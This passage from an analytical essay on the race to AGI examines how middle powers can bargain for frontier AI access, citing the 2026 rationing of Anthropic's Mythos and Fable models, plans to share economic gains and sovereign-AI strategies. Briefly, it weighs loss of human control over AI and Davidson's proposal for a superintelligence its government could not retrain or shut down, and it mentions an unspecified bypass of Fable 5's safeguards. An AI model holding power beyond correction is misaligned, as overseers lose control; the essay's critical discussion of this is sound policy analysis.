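That average assumes the government takes over late, inheriting a nearly finished system and keeping the staff who understand it. If it merged the companies years earlier, it could combine their researchers and methods, and the difference in c would mostly disappear as well. The choice of company would also matter less if the best safety researchers resigned in protest. An outsider who expects a late takeover should therefore care much more about how each company trains and tests its models than about who owns it, since ownership matters most if the winner stays in private hands.

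## What outside countries stand to lose and how they can bargain

People in other countries will need permission from whoever controls the first AGI to use it, whether that is an American company, the US government or the Chinese government. Their governments can bargain for that permission, but some are in a much stronger position than others.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply advanced chips or the machines and materials for making them, and they rely on American military support. India, Brazil and the Gulf states have large markets, money or energy, and they try to stay on good terms with both superpowers. Most poor countries have little that either superpower urgently needs. The winner could decide who gets the best models, how much of the new wealth flows abroad, and whether weaker countries can still refuse its demands.

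### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

The best recent evidence about access is how Anthropic and the US government rationed Claude Mythos in 2026. Foreign banks and power companies wanted the model so they could find flaws in their software before attackers did.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes to Anthropic's launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
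| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 goes to a few partners, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, goes on general sale |
| 12 June | Washington bars foreigners from both new models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Washington lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls, but many foreign partners are still waiting for Mythos 5 |
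| November | Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. The US government also had access to the model, Mythos, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that Britain was one of the few countries that could test it early. By mid-April, Anthropic was planning to give British banks access within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)).

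Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) did not name the countries that joined in June. Business Today (2026) repeats a list of 14 from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NATO and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also joined. India is the only one of the 14 countries that is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

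Japan got access to a model owned by Anthropic by negotiating with Washington, through a deal between the two countries' finance ministries. In Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), the finance minister says that the US Treasury secretary had promised access for the government and some banks in about two weeks, and that it took about three.

Being on the list did not guarantee quick access. The EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined in June, but a month later a European Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU was still in talks to get Mythos. In the meantime, the EU was using a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

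Ten days after the expansion, Washington issued its ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, Washington had cut off its allies over something that a Chinese model could already do.

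Four days later, Japan's finance minister still had no precise official explanation. The minister said it would be enough if Washington treated Japan on a "most-favored basis", according to another transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not understand why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using the best American models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

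The ban did little lasting damage. It ended after 18 days, whereas the McMahon Act kept Britain out of American nuclear weapons work for 12 years. Techzine reported that some organisations could still use the older Mythos Preview during the ban. But the US commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

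Anthropic's vetting of buyers limits access more than price does. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text that a user feeds in). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the new version at $8, about two-thirds less, but buyers still have to pass the vetting.

### The American and Chinese offers

Washington's main offer to other countries is Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on minerals, chips, computing and AI models. It had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters saw the draft but could not establish whether the department would send it.

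The apparent target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also apply to a joint AI project among American allies.

China's more useful offer is its cheap open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Their main weakness is the lag described earlier, which matters most for cyber defence.

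In 2025 Leicht worked out what a middle power would have to do under different American and Chinese policies. If both superpowers locked up their best models, it would have to choose a patron, make itself hard to replace, and prove that it could stop leaks. If both mainly wanted to sell AI, it would need only enough income to buy it, and could deal with both sides, much as India does now. The hardest case is if the United States restricts its best models while China gives good ones away. A country that chose the cheap Chinese models could then need an American one for its defence.

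The situation in late 2026 is closest to that hardest case, though American companies still sell very good models to almost anyone. Neutrality has worked so far for India, which got into the Mythos programme without giving up its ties to other powers. A neutral country also gives up little, because it can take the better offer each time. Neutrality would stop working if the US government required exclusive loyalty in exchange for access, and a country that had not yet chosen a side might then have to choose quickly.

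Outside countries' access to the most advanced AI may depend more on the size of the winner's lead than on the winner's nationality. With China a few months behind, the US government knows that a customer it turns away can go to a Chinese developer. Chinese developers might also stop giving their models away if they got ahead.

### Who would keep the economic gains

A country could have full access to AGI and still see most of the profit go abroad. Tom Davidson considers this problem in a plan for middle powers written for Forethought. He argues that AI creates little value by itself. A car company also needs factories, workers who can do physical jobs, experienced engineers, suppliers and a brand that customers trust. Economists call these complements to AI, because they and AI make each other more valuable.

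Davidson gives two reasons why the owners of complements might keep most of the gains. Inventors of widely useful technologies have often kept only a small part of the value they created, and several AI companies selling similar products would push each other's prices down. Most of the world's factories and skilled workers are also outside the United States. For an American win, the argument comes down to a short formula:

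**outsiders' share = (1 − developers' share) × the part of the rest that arises abroad**

The table uses invented numbers.

| Developers keep | Part of the rest that arises abroad | Outsiders' share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 70% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |

The first two rows differ only in how much the developers can charge. When competition keeps prices low, countries abroad get four times as much, so a merger of the leading American companies could cost outsiders more than an American victory over China. "Abroad" includes China, so if 20 of the 70 percentage points arose there, the remaining countries would get 40% in the first row and 10% in the second.

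In the last two rows, most of the work has moved to the United States. This could happen if AGI designed robots that made American factories cheaper to run than German or Korean ones. Davidson calls his argument optimistic and thinks that, by default, the United States could end up producing 99% of the world's output. His argument is therefore strongest for the first years after AGI, before the winner has had time to build its own complements.

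A Chinese win would change both numbers. If the winner gave its models away, developers might keep only 5% of the gains. If 60% of the rest arose outside China, outsiders would get 57% of the total, almost the same as in the best American case. But Chinese factories compete directly with those of Germany, Japan and South Korea. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the Brookings study. Countries that depend on manufacturing therefore have more to fear from a Chinese win than countries that mainly import manufactured goods, which might benefit from lower prices.

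Countries that export office work are in a worse position, because AI replaces what they sell. For example, an American retailer might pay $15,000 a year for a call-centre worker in Manila. If AI can do the job for $3,000, the retailer saves $12,000 by switching and the AI company earns $3,000. The Philippines loses the whole $15,000, whether the AI is American or Chinese.

Governments would lose revenue as well. Leicht and Ball warn that income could move from workers to owners, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. Most governments can tax their own workers much more easily than foreign shareholders. They would need a new source of money before they could support people who lost their jobs.

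### What a dominant winner could do to weaker countries

Amadori and colleagues have also modelled the race from the point of view of middle powers. They assume that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. In their model, the race then ends with one country dominating all the others, people losing control of AI, or a war that the losing side starts while it still can. Middle powers can't win the race or stop it on their own, so their future depends on a contest they can't influence.

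The paper's term for siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins is the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron must win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a catastrophic war. If the chances of these three outcomes are 60%, 80% and 80%, the wager has about a 38% chance of success. Even if it succeeds, the ally would have no defence if its patron turned on it. In January 2025, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic pressure to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

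An alliance gives no protection against the ally. Japan and Germany depend on American nuclear weapons, which could deter China but not the United States. A winner could also coerce a poor country without force, by threatening to turn off the AI that runs its banks and tax offices.

Amadori and colleagues are less sure what would happen if AI progress stalled before AI could automate its own research, but they still see dangers, such as American or Chinese companies automating so much of a middle power's economy that the country has little left to bargain with. Amadori and colleagues' main argument assumes that a lead can only grow, and there is little sign of that yet.

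Because no middle power alone could force a superpower to stop, Amadori and colleagues want them to apply pressure together. Joint pressure would address loss of control and war, which would harm outsiders whoever won. To be credible, it would have to work on both superpowers, because China would benefit if only the Americans stopped. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could slow American developers by withholding chipmaking machines and chips, but China already does without the best of these. The coalition would therefore also need a threat that mattered to Beijing, such as closing its markets to Chinese exports, which would raise prices for the coalition's own consumers.

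The United States could also retaliate. Brookings lists limits on chip sales, stricter terms for cloud computing, tariffs on semiconductors and the use of security ties to deter countries. A ban on new chips would also take time to have an effect, because existing chips would keep running. If a developer expected its compute to triple in a year, a complete cut-off would leave it with the compute it started with, a third of what it had planned. That might matter a great deal if AGI were five years away, but very little if it were six months away.

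### Davidson's plan to keep some leverage

Davidson accepts much of this bleak picture but thinks the United States needs its allies to beat China. He wants the allies to trade their help for guaranteed access to the best AI, on the same terms as American companies. That should keep their economies and armed forces strong while AI improves. If it failed, they would use whatever leverage they had left to make sure the winner's AI refused to help conquer them.

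Several of his suggestions are fairly cheap. Allies could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy shares in the developers. The June ban shows that a company's promise of access is worth little if its government can override it in an afternoon. Anthropic's ordinary shares also carry almost no control over the company. A data centre on an ally's territory would at least give that ally physical control of the chips.

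The most important threat in Davidson's plan is that countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would switch to selling their chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies if Washington refused them access. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

Whether Washington would believe an ally's threat to turn to China depends on how good Chinese AI is. Suppose a cut-off from American AI would leave the ally 10 points worse off. Chinese AI would make up for 7 of those points, but Washington would punish the ally for turning to China, which would take away 5. Turning to China would then leave the ally 8 points worse off instead of 10, so the threat is credible. If Chinese AI made up for only 3 points, turning to China would leave the ally 12 points worse off, and the threat would be a bluff. The Netherlands and Japan therefore weaken their own bargaining position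 when they limit sales of chipmaking machines to China at Washington's request, because the limits hold back Chinese AI.

The threat also works only if all the suppliers keep to it. Each could do better by making a separate deal, and Japan's request for most-favoured treatment shows how tempting that is. An ally that openly prepared to help China would also find it hard to win American goodwill by supporting US foreign policy, which is another of Davidson's suggestions.

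Allies might still fear that the United States would break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. To address this, Davidson borrows the AI Futures Project's idea of a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The switch would make the American promise believable, but no American government is likely to accept it except in desperation. A false alarm or a hacker could also set it off.

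### Binding the winner's AI

In the second, more radical half of the plan, the United States would train its superintelligence never to attack its allies or interfere with their independence. Americans could still become far richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks Washington might agree, because it has little wish to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation in return.

He also explains why it might fail. The promise would bind the United States only if the country could never retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it or send soldiers to destroy its computers. In effect, Americans would have to hand lasting military and political power to a machine, which an ally worried about losing control of AI should not want either.

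Allies also couldn't easily check that the promise was binding. Inspectors might be able to confirm how a developer had trained a model, but to check this promise they would need to know whether the US government could defeat its own AI if it tried. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Allies will have less to bargain with the longer they wait. Davidson therefore suggests that they start now with smaller demands, such as that the US government publish the principles that guide the AI it uses and require powerful military AI to obey international law. The government would give up little and commit to little by agreeing, but officials, journalists and judges would gain a standard to hold it to while people could still overrule the AI.

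### Building some of it at home

Other researchers want middle powers to depend less on promises. Chatham House's research paper on "sovereign AI", *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), says some dependence on the US and China is unavoidable and recommends four ways to gain more control. The assessments in the table are not from the paper.

| Strategy | Countries it could suit | Main cost | How it could fail |
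|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Long and expensive investment | The winner learns to do without the product |
| Align with one superpower | Countries that already rely on its army | Less freedom to deal with the other | The patron changes its mind |
| Share sovereignty with other countries | EU members and similar democracies | Slow decisions and quarrels over jobs | Members make separate deals |
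| Hedge with AI from several countries | India, Indonesia, the Gulf states | Running and checking several systems | A supplier demands exclusivity |

Brookings favours a mixture of sharing and hedging. It suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money and data to build AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years but admits that the most likely sources of public money can provide only tens of billions. The EU's programme for giant AI data centres aims to raise about €30 billion, while five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026.

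A successful national project may still depend on the US government. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is building AI for robots and factories. It plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could restrict its supply of replacements. Stocks of spare chips and open-weight models would keep essential services going for a while, perhaps long enough to outlast a dispute like the one in June.

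Neither Davidson nor Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks a middle power should spend its money trying to match the best American models on its own. Leicht recommends building domestic models that are good enough for essential work and contracting with several foreign suppliers for the rest. In May, a month before the ban, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". That has proved right for Mythos, though not for Fable.

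Leicht has also considered a bolder plan for middle powers to build a frontier model together and give it away. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Washington would probably object. If the joint model stayed four months behind the best American one, terrorists would get every dangerous ability four months after the Americans did, and American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. He doubts the project will happen. His fallback, as Reed summarises it, is for countries to own whatever remains scarce when intelligence is cheap. But the United States would have a strong reason to start making those things itself.

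### Countries with less to offer

The Gulf states are strengthening their position by investing in AI infrastructure, energy and ports so that both superpowers come to rely on them, as Marks describes in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*. The United Arab Emirates also wants a say in the rules. One of its ministers, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls on AI "rather than having something that gets imposed".

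Regulation costs less than some other forms of leverage, but it is weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions legally requires developers to test their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers, but a company could find it easier to leave a small market than to change its model to comply. African countries could gain more leverage from such rules by adopting them together.

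ISS Africa's *Africa’s middle-power conundrum* advises the continent's leading states to turn their niche assets into leverage. Minerals are an obvious candidate, but owning them is not always enough. In the 1940s, Britain could use uranium from the Congo as leverage in Washington, but the Congolese could not, because Belgium ruled them and decided who could buy it.

A poor country has at least one protection that needs nobody's consent. It can download the best open-weight models while developers still release them, and share the cost of the chips to run them with its neighbours. These models would not protect it from a hostile superintelligence, and they would slowly go out of date. But clinics and schools could keep using them whoever won the race, even if the winner stopped selling to foreigners.
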